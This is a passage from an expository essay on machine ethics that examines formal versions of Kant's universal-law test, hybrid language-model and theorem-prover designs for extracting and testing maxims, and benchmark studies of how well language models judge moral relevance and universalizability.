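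They represent a decision as an "action plan", which states an agent's reasons and the act that those reasons justify. In their main example, somebody sees wristwatches on open display in a shop and steals one:

`C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)`

C₁ means that agent a would like to have an item on display, C₂ that a can get away with stealing it, and A₁ that a will steal it. The arrow means that a regards the reasons as justifying the act, which differs from ordinary implication. An action plan is much like a maxim, except that the goal is included among the reasons instead of being stated separately.

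The test is what they call the generalization principle: a rational agent must believe that the reasons for an act are consistent with everyone to whom they apply acting the same way. In symbols, a plan with reasons C and act A is generalizable if and only if

`◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )`

The part in the outer brackets describes a world where everyone has the plan, `a`'s reasons still apply, and `a` still acts on them. `P` means that such a world is physically possible, and `◇ₐ` means that `a` can rationally believe this.

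Putting the theft into this formula gives a "test proposition": the thief can rationally believe that it is possible for everyone to steal under these conditions while the thief still gets away with it. An act is ethical only if its test proposition is true. Kim and colleagues judge this one false because shops would install security measures, so the theft is unethical. To find evidence, someone could ask shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread.

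The second example is an ambulance whose driver, or software, uses the siren and lights whenever they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner. The test proposition is that sirens could still speed up ambulances if all ambulances used them on every trip, emergency or not. If the evidence shows that most drivers would then ignore sirens, the plan fails the test.

In Mara's case, a language model would judge in one step whether her excuse could still keep her the contract if every freelancer in her position made the same excuse. F1 and F2 cover separate parts of that question. Using the model leaves fewer formulas to get wrong, but a reader would no longer see which assumption about clients the verdict depends on.

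Kim and colleagues treat two further principles in the same way. Their utility principle requires that the agent can rationally believe the act produces at least as much total benefit as any alternative that passes the other tests. Under this principle, whether a driver may push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap depends partly on local custom, because the move is dangerous where other drivers don't expect it. Custom matters here because it affects what drivers will do, but it doesn't by itself make the move right or wrong.

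The autonomy principle forbids an action plan that the agent must believe is inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has consented. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the street if no cars are coming, and you pull her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed. You have used force, but your plan doesn't conflict with hers, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

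In a harder case, a driver can brake for a pedestrian but has another car close behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver should brake. Not braking is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans, while braking is consistent with the other driver's plans because it is possible that no collision will follow, "even if this is improbable".

They did not build a system, but they suggest that software could generate the test propositions automatically and that machine learning could then help determine which are true. They call generating the propositions fairly straightforward for generalization and autonomy. The part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions would have to consist of if-then rules, so that there are action plans to test.

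### Does the learned part do no moral work?

Kim and colleagues write that learning does "none of the normative work" in their approach, because it only evaluates the test propositions. This is right about the principle. If a survey found that most people approve of shoplifting, the thief's test proposition would stay the same, and the learned model would still only have to predict how shops react. But the verdict also depends on judgments that are neither part of the principle nor plain facts.

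The test's result depends partly on what counts as possible. It is physically possible for every shop to leave its watches on an open counter while everybody steals them. Taken literally, the test therefore lets the theft pass, because the thief can rationally believe that the imagined world is physically possible. Kim and colleagues reject the theft because shops would react. In the braking case, however, they accept an outcome as possible even if it is improbable. Counting improbable outcomes would let the thief appeal to improbably careless shopkeepers, but if only likely outcomes count, braking may violate the other driver's autonomy whenever a crash is likely. Data about shops and drivers can't show which standard is right, so someone has to choose one before the learned model can judge what is possible.

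Kim and colleagues' notation leaves this choice open. They borrow symbols from modal logic to state their principles more exactly, but deliberately define neither rules of deduction nor a formal semantics, so a theorem prover couldn't run the test as written. In the formula, everyone *regards* the reasons as justifying theft. A prover would also need a rule for inferring from this that everyone actually steals.

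The reasons matter even more. Kim and colleagues require an action plan to contain the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. The theft plan is about items in a shop, for example, because it makes no difference to the thief's justification that the item is a watch. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper that introduced this logic, show how much depends on the requirement. An ambulance driver is stuck in heavy traffic, late for an appointment with his boss, and turns on the siren although there is no emergency. His reasons might be either of these:

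- He is late for an appointment with his boss, the traffic will make him late unless he uses the siren, and he can get away with it.
- It is really important to be on time, he will be late unless he uses the siren, and he can get away with it.

The narrow plan passes. Drivers are rarely late for their bosses in heavy traffic, so the driver could still get away with it if every ambulance driver did the same. The general plan fails, because the city would crack down if drivers used their sirens whenever they were in a hurry. The driver's action and the facts about cities and sirens are the same in both versions.

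Hooker and Kim answer that which reasons the driver has is a fact about him, and we can find it out by asking what he would do in other cases. If he would also use the siren when he is late to pick up his children from day care, the boss was never part of his reasons. This is a good answer for people, at least when we know them well enough to say what they would do. It responds to the same worry that led Olson to leave circumstances out of maxims altogether.

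The answer is weaker for a machine, because a programmer can write a rule about bosses and heavy traffic that the machine will follow exactly, without doing anything similar for day care. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so we would have to ask why the programmer wanted the rule, and the code doesn't contain that information. Somebody has to judge whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and that judgment can reverse the test's result.

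The claim about learning therefore holds only if people state the reasons and fix the standard of possibility. Kim and colleagues mostly assume that people do both, since designers would write the action plans as rules. But they mention that engineers could derive approximate rules from a trained system and perhaps test those. Learning would then supply the reasons as well as the facts, and so do some of the normative work. The same is true of a language model that reads Mara's story and writes down her reasons.

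### The model and the prover take turns

In the extract-then-prove design, the program stops if the model leaves out a fact the proof needs. A refinement loop instead returns the failed proof to the model, which revises its premises and tries again.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built an early loop of this kind. It explains why a given act, such as "I crushed the frog", is wrong. People supplied rules in advance, including one that physical harm to an animal violates a norm of care. The language model guesses which norm the act violates and writes supporting facts, such as that a frog is an animal, crushing is compression and compression is a pushing force. It also translates the facts into a logic programming language, and a solver tries to prove a violation. If no proof succeeds,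 or if the solver proves a different violation from the one the model guessed, the program keeps the facts used in the proof, asks the model for missing ones and starts another round.

The solver that Quan and colleagues chose accepts inexact matches between terms if their word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use words, are similar enough. In the frog example, "pushing force" matches "physical harm" with a score of 0.823, above the required 0.5, and this match completes the proof. The same match would imply that a farmer who gently pushes a cow through a gate harms the cow. Whether an act counts as harm is a moral judgment or close to one, and here it depended on the solver's measure of word similarity.

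Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, use Isabelle, the prover that Singh used, which doesn't accept such approximate matches. Their loop has four stages:

1. A language model translates a premise, a conclusion and an explanation into formulas.
2. The program checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to derive the conclusion.
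4. If the attempt fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, for up to three rounds.

In one example, a severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion to prove is that you ought to treat the patient. According to the explanation, a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but this one doesn't express an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains. In one run, the proof failed at the step from the claim about autonomy to the obligation to treat, and the model set out to write a clearer link between them.

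This works well when somebody has already decided what the proof should establish. Farjami and colleagues give the program the conclusion, and Quan and colleagues give it acts that are wrong. In a universal-law test, we don't know the verdict in advance, so a failed proof is ambiguous. If the model omits F2, the proof against Mara fails because a fact is missing. The proof against Ben, who really was ill, fails because he has done nothing wrong. A loop that treats every failure as a missing premise will prompt the model for another one in both cases.

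The model might then write that clients never believe freelancers who say they were ill, and the prover would reject Ben's maxim. A consistency check could catch this premise because, if it were true, Ben's explanation couldn't work even once, whatever other people did. But the check would not catch the subtler claim that clients stop believing the explanation once every sick freelancer gives it. That claim is false, or at least very doubtful, but it is consistent with everything else in the proof.

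Farjami and colleagues already have much of what a Kantian system would need. In their program, language models write formulas for Isabelle in four logics, including the Carmo and Jones logic that Singh extended with Kant's rule. A Kantian system would also need a corrected version of that rule and a step that produces maxims. The existing program rejects contradictory premises, but a maxim fails a universal-law test when it leads to a contradiction. The program would therefore have to check that the facts and the agent's own plan are consistent with each other before adding the universal law.

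## Can a language model find the right maxim in a real situation?

A prover reasons validly from whatever maxim it is given, so a hybrid system depends on the language model to choose the right one. For Mara, the translator who blamed a missed deadline on an illness she never had, the maxim that seemed obvious was to claim illness when late and not ill, in order to keep the contract. She also sent an email, reassured a client and protected her income. These descriptions of what she did are just as true, and a maxim built on one of them might pass the test.

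### One act, many descriptions

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but just a lie, such as a lie told in certain circumstances. She similarly complained that Mill overlooked that murder and theft can be described in other ways. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill treats this objection as a threat to any attempt to base ethics on principles.

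Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, retells Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house to kill a group of Nazis. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants, all at once. According to Vaccarino Bremner, everyone could move their arms, but poisoning the inhabitants leads to a contradiction. On the practical reading, we can't tell whether even the poisoning leads to a contradiction until we know his goal. If he wants to stop the Nazis from killing others, everyone doing the same would serve that goal quite well.

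The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives an example in which each new fact reverses the verdict:

1. You are causing someone pain, so you are doing something wrong.
2. The pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offense, so you are not doing something wrong.
3. The court convicted the person unjustly, so you are doing something wrong after all.

Dancy objects that Kant's test can evaluate a maxim but can't tell us whether the punishment or the conviction belongs in it. The first two lines also create a problem for a theorem prover, because they contradict each other whenever somebody carries out a legal punishment if they are read as ordinary implications. The nonmonotonic logic that Powers considered would let the second line override the first, but somebody would still have to notice that there was a trial.

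A longer list of exceptions won't solve this. Anscombe points out that if you order potatoes and the grocer delivers them with a bill, you normally owe him money, but special circumstances can change that, and we can always imagine further circumstances that change it back. For example, you might owe nothing if the order was an exercise for new staff, but owe him after all if you then took the potatoes home and ate them. People stop adding facts when they judge that they have the important ones, and a program that extracts maxims would have to do the same.

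### Tailoring the maxim

A person can also choose a description because it gives the verdict they want, which philosophers call tailoring. Singh's example is the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy ...". Few people have that name, so their lies would not destroy trust in general. Singh says the maxim passes the test although it should not.

The example needs a small repair, because in Kant's universalized world everybody knows about the law, and a lender who saw the name John Doe on the application would refuse the loan. The trick works better with a rare circumstance the lender can't see, such as a scar on the left knee. Lenders would know that people with such scars lie, but they couldn't tell which applicants had them and would probably go on lending.

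Olson's example of describing a murder as the destruction of a collection of cells leaves out the fact that matters instead of adding an irrelevant one. Dropping circumstances from maxims, as Olson does, doesn't help with this. It also doesn't fully stop John Doe, because he could build the irrelevant detail into the name of the act. If somebody defines a predicate for lies told by people with scarred knees, Olson's universalizing step will leave it intact.

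An innocent act can also fail the test if its maxim is badly described. Singh discusses a maxim in which the circumstance is being a man, the act is marrying another man, and the goal is to share a life with him. Critics say this maxim fails because sexual reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the man's real maxim is to marry the man he loves, which everyone can act on. Singh notes that finding this version requires the social knowledge that people generally marry for love and not just because of their partner's gender. On the practical reading, the first version should pass too, since two men could still spend their lives together in a world with no more children. But a program that looked for any bad result would probably reject it.

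### Two Kantian answers

O'Neill answers that the agent's own principle determines which description counts. Her *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* describes a maxim as the principle on which people see themselves as acting. John Doe would presumably tell the same lie if his name were Richard Roe, so his name is not part of his principle, even if he says it is. Hooker and Kim used the same kind of counterfactual question to find the ambulance driver's real reasons for turning on the siren.

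This deals well with deliberate tailoring, but it is less convincing when people sincerely see their acts in a way that suits them. Vaccarino Bremner mentions Hannah Arendt's example of Adolf Eichmann, who believed he was acting on Kantian principles while he organized transports to the Nazi death camps. If a maxim is whatever principle the agent sees, then an agent who fails to see what is morally important will have a maxim that leaves it out, and the test cannot correct the omission.

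O'Neill also thinks critics have confused a spectator's standpoint with that of someone who has to act. She considers it important to notice that one child is bullying another, but thinks this comes before practical judgment, which concerns whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner objects that seeing the scene as bullying rather than teasing already suggests how to respond. Whoever is right about the term "practical judgment", something has to choose between "bullying" and "teasing" before a program's prover gets a formula.

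Barbara Herman puts more weight on this perception. She argues that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up. These rules help them notice features that a maxim should take into account, such as someone being in pain or relying on a promise. The rules don't determine what is right or wrong, and people apply the Kantian test afterwards. O'Neill's essay *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) quotes Herman as writing that a moral agent "must be trained to perceive situations in terms of their morally significant features".

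One objection is that this account may not be faithful to Kant. Herman bases the rules on a passage about our awareness of the moral law, but O'Neill reads that passage as about the status of practical reason, not about judgment. Vaccarino Bremner adds that the passage leads directly to the Formula of Universal Law, so it can hardly support rules independent of that formula.

The more serious objection here is that upbringing can teach people to overlook things. Someone raised among slaveholders may have learned to see the sale of a human being as a sale of property, and would then write maxims about property. Similarly, a language model could plausibly learn rules of salience from text, since people often write about what matters, but it would also learn to overlook what those people habitually ignored. Kim and colleagues wanted to keep moral principles out of the learned part of their system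 for this reason, and using a language model to extract maxims would reintroduce some of them.

Vaccarino Bremner proposes that principles and particular cases correct each other. A principle directs our attention to certain facts, and a fact that doesn't fit can lead us to revise the principle.

### Is attention to words a kind of judgment?

Sanwoolu (2025) builds on this proposal in *Kantian Deontology for AI*. She accepts that AI systems are not moral agents and lack practical judgment. But she argues that the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has a functional equivalent of this judgment that lets it form maxims sensitive to context.

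Her example of human judgment is a promise to give Toby $5,000. The agent starts with the maxim of always keeping promises, then notices that this promise was made under duress. On Vaccarino Bremner's account, as Sanwoolu applies it, the agent revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress and tests the new version, which Sanwoolu says passes.

That sentence is closer to a verdict than a maxim, because it already calls the act acceptable and doesn't mention a goal. A proper version might be "When someone has forced a promise out of me, I will break it in order to keep my money". If everyone did this, forced promises would become worthless, but people would still keep their money, so the maxim passes on the practical reading. But this doesn't explain how the agent knew to include the duress. A maxim of breaking promises to people called Toby might also pass if worded carefully,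 so the revision helps only someone who already knows that duress matters and the name doesn't.

Sanwoolu thinks that a transformer can do something similar because of self-attention, a mechanism that weighs how each word in a text bears on the others. She compares "Speak no lies" with "He lies down", where a reader uses "speak" and "down" to work out what "lies" means. For Kant, judgment places a particular case under a general concept, and Sanwoolu argues that both the human reader and the transformer do this when they give the word the right meaning. She infers that transformers have a capacity akin to practical judgment, which places acts under principles.

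The example shows sensitivity to context only in interpreting a word. A model can understand every word in John Doe's maxim and still include his name. Self-attention also gives weight to words that are important for processing the text, which may not be the morally important ones. The weather, for example, may matter a great deal for predicting the next sentence of a story but have no bearing on whether the hero may break his promise.

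A transformer trained on enough moral argument may still learn to recognize moral relevance, partly through self-attention. But the architecture alone is no evidence either way, because a transformer with random weights has self-attention too. If "functionally equivalent" means doing the same job, we have to look at how well the trained model does it.

Dunn's *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* (2024), one of Sanwoolu's main sources, argues that practical judgment involves feeling, but Sanwoolu sets that part aside. If Dunn is right, a functional equivalent of practical judgment would need something that plays the role of feeling, perhaps by making another person's distress stand out from the rest of a scene. The "lies" example gives no reason to expect a language model to have this.

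Sanwoolu makes several of these concessions herself. She calls the model's context sensitivity a simulation based on statistical patterns, and says that choosing words is not moral decision-making. In a University of Kansas news article, she says more cautiously that AI systems "might still approximate" the way people take context into account. This claim is easier to defend, and a good approximation would be enough for a useful program.

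She also suggests training models on the behavior of a Kantian agent by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. This method has the original problem, because many goals fit the same behavior. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices out of duty and one who does it to keep customers may have identical sales records.

### Harry's oven

Sanwoolu tried her idea on Google's Gemini in 2024. She told it that "Harry baked bread in an inefficient oven", and asked it to imagine being a Kantian, state Harry's maxim and say whether it could be universalized. After its first answer she asked for other possible maxims, and Gemini gave three more:

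| Harry's maxim, according to Gemini | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven to bake bread, even though it wastes energy and resources | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency, to achieve his goals | Likely fails |
| Use the inefficient oven because he cannot afford a better one | Might pass or fail, depending on the framing and context |
| Use the inefficient oven this one time, but work toward a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

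Gemini rejected the second maxim because innovation would stagnate and resources would run down, which Sanwoolu criticizes as an argument about consequences. She thinks a Kantian would also reject the maxim, but because Harry will sometimes need the resources that universal waste would use up, so he can't will that everyone waste them. This depends on the factual premise that inefficient appliances would exhaust something Harry needs. On the practical reading, the first two maxims probably pass, since people with bad ovens can still bake bread.

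She takes the third maxim as evidence for her view, because Gemini considered that Harry might be poor. But the sentence about Harry doesn't mention money, so Gemini was making up a fact rather than responding to a relevant one. Gemini also assumed that Harry knows his oven is inefficient. If he doesn't, "even though it wastes energy" can't be part of the principle on which he sees himself as acting, so the first maxim isn't his.

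The fourth maxim looks tailored to pass the test. Sanwoolu sees a semblance of moral progress in it and connects it with Kant's duty to improve oneself. But Lena could just as well say that she will make a false promise this once and work toward being more honest. Gemini rated the version with the excuse as the most likely to pass, which should worry anyone who wants to use such a model to extract maxims.

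So the dialogue supports a weaker claim than Sanwoolu's. Gemini could produce several maxims that fit the act, and its suggestions show some knowledge of which further facts might matter. But it didn't identify which maxim was Harry's, and Kantians invoked practical judgment to make that choice. Gemini had only one sentence to go on, so the best reply would have been to ask whether Harry could afford a better oven and whether he knew about the waste. The dialogue is also a single conversation with an old model, with no human comparison, and Sanwoolu notes that nobody had trained Gemini to apply Kant's test.

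### Do models notice what matters?

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues provide better evidence from two experiments on whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. They suspected that most tests of moral reasoning already single out these features for the model. A typical test story leaves out irrelevant details, uses words like "steal" that already carry a judgment, and ends with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect a short story to mention only what matters. For example, a story would describe Harry's oven as inefficient only if the inefficiency was going to be important.

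In the first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 stories from published research. Six language models and a group of people without philosophical training listed the relevant features of each story, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 30 of 351 unpublished narratives. They had GPT-4o rewrite these to remove morally loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant details, and an independent moral philosopher picked the best 12. This time professional philosophers also answered, and 586 new assessors compared the answers.

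Kilov and colleagues report the results as log-odds, which convert into the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the one by a person without philosophical training:

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
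| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four models beat people on the published stories, but on the new ones none did, and three did worse than people. In the second experiment, the models did not differ significantly from people at attaching reasons to features or at reaching a clear conclusion. In a hybrid system, a theorem prover would take over the reasoning, where these models kept up with people, but the model would still have to find the relevant features, where some of them did worse than people.

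I would not put too much weight on the size of the drop.

The two experiments used different stories, respondents and assessors, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole difference in results. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each story but used each model's first answer, which favored the people. There was no answer key, and assessors did not rate the philosophers above other people. This may mean that philosophers are no better at the task, or that the assessors couldn't recognize better answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. Still, the experiments show that good results on tidy stories don't guarantee good results on messy ones.

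The stories about Lena and Mara are tidy in the same way. We learn in two sentences that Mara took on too much work, that she wasn't ill and that she wanted to keep the contract. A program in real use might get three weeks of emails about invoices, a broken printer and a holiday that mention her overwork only once, in a message to another client.

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related skill. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on the main ethical theories and asked models to recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the expected claims and adds few others. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

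Follow-up experiments with five models suggested that much of the shortfall came from the format. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on that task from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Removing the source text often raised scores and otherwise barely lowered them, probably because these well-known arguments were already in the models' training data.

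This is only indirect evidence about maxims, since the material in an encyclopedia has already been selected for relevance, and Kierans and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. But when asked for conclusions, models often listed three to six where the researchers expected one, much as Gemini did with Harry, and this matters for any program that needs a single maxim. Requiring exactly one answer raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20, because Gemini's one answer was often wrong.

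Kierans and colleagues also write that almost no tests check whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a new situation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls measuring moral competence a major unsolved challenge, partly because a moral judgment involves many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. Benchmarks of moral verdicts are much more common, but a model can reach the usual verdict on Mara's lie without stating her maxim correctly.

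### What a text can't reveal

Even a model that detected every relevant feature could not always infer the agent's purpose. Mara and Ben, the freelancer who really was ill, could send their clients identical emails. A program given only the email could not determine whose maxim it was testing.

The model can copy the purpose if a narrator states it, but otherwise has to infer one, and will probably choose one that people often have in such situations. This guess may be right most of the time and still be wrong about Lena, who might want the 300 euros for her rent or might be testing how much her colleague trusts her. More text narrows the possibilities, but O'Neill's version of a maxim also depends on what the person would do in situations that never arose, which no record of events contains.

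Asking the agent helps to some extent. A program could ask Lena whether she would make the same promise to a bank, or whether she would make it if she needed the money for a concert. Models seem reasonably good at noticing what information is missing. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat people at identifying further information that would matter, but did worse at finding the relevant features. But Lena may give a flattering answer, or be mistaken about herself, as Kant warned.

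The problem is smaller when the person using the program has not acted yet. Lena can then treat each candidate maxim as a proposal and decide which one she is willing to act on. She still has to be honest, but the program no longer has to infer a hidden purpose. Maxim extraction is therefore more promising for advising people on their own plans than for judging other people's behavior.

### Could Moral Stories test maxim extraction?

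Measuring how well a model extracts maxims requires examples where the correct maxim is known. Moral Stories, a dataset that Denis Emelin and colleagues released in 2020, comes fairly close to providing them. It contains about 12,000 short stories written by crowdworkers. Each story states a social norm, a situation, a character's intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that violates it, and the consequences of both actions.

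The situation, action and intention correspond roughly to the circumstances, act and goal of a maxim. A researcher could give a model only the situation and one action, then compare the goal it infers with the intention the writer recorded. Because the writer decides a fictional character's purpose, this test has a correct answer, which is rarely available for actions in real life.

The situation in each story, though, includes names and details that don't belong in a maxim's circumstances, and the dataset doesn't mark which details do. The stories are also short and tidy. Kilov and colleagues took three of their published stories from this dataset and warn that models may have seen such stories in training. Each story pairs the same intention with both a good and a bad action, so a model could infer the intention perfectly without understanding what makes the bad action wrong. The norms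 are ordinary social norms, so breaking one doesn't mean that a maxim fails Kant's test.

Researchers could fix much of this by writing new stories, adding irrelevant material and having several people mark which circumstances belong in the maxim. They would have to accept more than one wording to avoid the scoring problems that Kierans and colleagues found. They would also have to choose between the Kantian accounts of the correct maxim. If O'Neill is right, it is the one the character sees herself as acting on, even if she has overlooked something terrible. On Herman's view, it also has to include what a morally trained person would have noticed, so the correct answers would depend on the moral training of the people who mark the stories.

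## How well do language models judge universalizability on their own?

Once a language model has a suitable maxim, the simplest design is to have the same model test it. If models could do this reliably, the system would not need a theorem prover. Their reliability is hard to measure because they have learned the usual verdict on most moral questions and can give it without applying the test.

### What a correct answer has to do

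To answer correctly, a model has to test the maxim as given. Mara's maxim is only about giving a false excuse for late work, so a model that evaluates a world where everybody lies is testing a different maxim, and that world is much easier to condemn.

The model then has to describe the universalized world, where every freelancer in Mara's position makes the excuse and clients know it, and determine whether the excuse would still keep her the contract. If it answers that clients would lose money, it has identified a bad result but no contradiction. Gemini made this mistake about Harry's oven when it answered that innovation would stagnate. If the excuse would still work, the model can look for a contradiction in the will, but it has to identify what Mara would be giving up and explain why every agent must will it.

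To catch a model that only repeats common opinion, a good set of test cases needs some maxims on which common opinion and Kant's test disagree:

| Maxim | Common opinion | Practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| When I am late and was not ill, I will claim illness to keep the contract | Wrong | Fails |
| When I am late because I was ill, I will tell the client so to keep the contract | Fine | Passes |
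| When I visit a popular museum, I will go at opening time to avoid the crowd | Fine | Fails |
| When I hate someone, I will kill them so that they are dead | Wrong | Passes |

If everyone went to the museum at opening time to avoid the crowd, the crowd would be there at opening time, so the maxim defeats its own goal. Most people would see this as a problem with the test, but a model told to apply the practical reading should still report that the maxim fails. A model that permits the museum visit and forbids killing out of hatred has probably followed common opinion or switched to another reading. The prompt has to name the reading, because the killing maxim fails on Kleingeld's.

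### The Kantian part of MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) came fairly close to measuring how well language models judge universalizability. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, with more than 23,000 grading criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A separate part, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories: Kant's, Bentham's utilitarianism (the right act is the one with the best overall consequences), Aristotle's virtue ethics (the right act is what a person of good character would do), and two that base morality on agreement, Scanlon's (on principles nobody could reasonably reject) and Gauthier's (on rules self-interested bargainers would accept).

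For each theory, ten dilemmas are everyday questions a person might ask an AI adviser, ten are situations in which an AI has to act, and ten come from ethics literature, debates and case studies. In one dilemma from the full collection, someone wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

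An expert wrote at least 20 yes-or-no criteria for each dilemma, using only the assigned theory, and a second expert revised them. Each criterion is weighted from +3, for something a good answer must include, to −3, for a very serious error. The models received the dilemma and a definition of the theory, and had to reason and decide on that basis. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then checked the answers against every criterion.

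The score is the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns. An answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the error it describes. Suppose a rubric for Mara gave +3 for stating her maxim, +3 for asking whether clients would still believe the excuse if everyone in her position made it, and −2 for condemning the lie because clients lose money. An answer that met the first criterion, missed the second and made the error in the third would earn 3 points out of 8, or 37.5 out of 100.

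Chiu and colleagues graded both the final answers and the thinking traces, which are the texts that models write before they answer. The averages for 14 models from 2025 were:

| Theory | Final answers | Thinking traces |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Bentham | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Aristotle | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| Scanlon | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| Gauthier | 68.8 | 56.7 |

GPT-5's final answers on Kant scored highest, at 81.3, and Claude Sonnet 4's scored lowest, at 70.4. Scores for the reasoning traces varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.9 for its answers but 44.6 for its traces. The low trace score may be due more to poor summaries than to poor reasoning, because companies with closed models usually release only a summary of the trace.

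### What a Kantian score measures

The definition of Kant's theory given to experts and models includes universalizability, the idea that it is wrong to act on a principle that you "cannot consistently decide everyone should act on". But it also includes treating others as ends in themselves, and duties to respect rights, to improve oneself and to promote the happiness of others. A model could make a respectable Kantian argument that Mara uses her client as a mere means and violates his rights, without imagining a universalized world. Chiu and colleagues report one Kantian score per model, so GPT-5 could have scored 81.3 with either excellent or poor judgments of universalizability. Someone could find out by separately counting the Kantian criteria about what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim.

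The dilemmas also don't come with a maxim. They describe a situation and ask whether to do something, so the model has to choose the maxim as well as test it. If it scores badly, we can't tell which step went wrong.

Each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, so the table also doesn't show that models understand Kant better than Gauthier. The Kantian criteria may have been easier to meet. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the academic literature discusses Kant and utilitarianism more often, or that training on human preferences favors them. Either could be true, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations from a difference in difficulty.

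Answer length also affects the score, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The two Claude models wrote the shortest answers in this part of the benchmark and had the two lowest Kantian scores. Six lines were enough to prove that Mara's maxim fails, but that proof would probably score poorly on a rubric with 20 criteria.

Chiu and colleagues had human experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the general dilemmas, which aren't tied to a theory. These answers averaged 53 out of 100 by the same formula, while the models' final answers to the general dilemmas averaged 72. The models don't necessarily reason better than the experts, since they wrote considerably more, but a score in the seventies clearly doesn't indicate mediocre philosophical reasoning.

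A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. Chiu and colleagues wanted this result, because reasonable people disagree about hard dilemmas and the rubrics shouldn't favor one side. One general rubric, about whether to continue a Himalayan climb with a sick team member, gives its heaviest penalty for claiming that one option is universally correct. But a universal-law test has a right answer once somebody has fixed the maxim, the facts and the reading, so its grader should give a lot of weight to which conclusion the model reaches.

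### Are the rubrics too strict?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026) argues that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. It reanalyzes the benchmark's 500 public general dilemmas with newer models.

The models first did the same task as the human experts, which was to write rubrics. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics, and GPT-5.4's covered 88%. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 71 and 68. The models could evidently produce many relevant points that they left out of their answers, which is reasonable, since a good answer doesn't list everything that might matter.

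Zhu and Lazar then checked the criteria against the instructions for *MoReBench*, which say that a criterion should fit most good answers and not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the human criteria broke this rule and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.0 to 90.2, GPT-5.4 from 70.2 to 89.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.6 to 88.9. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped rewrite the criteria used to score them, but the other models gained about as much, so there is no sign that the two favored themselves.

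This is good evidence that the original scores depended heavily on wording. Many human criteria combined several demands, and an answer that met most of those demands got no credit. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 with the new criteria, less than a point below GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify and weigh moral considerations. Another explanation is that the new criteria are so easy that almost any sensible answer meets them. Both may be true, but we can't use a test that barely separates Gemma from GPT-5.4 to judge which is better at finding a contradiction in a maxim.

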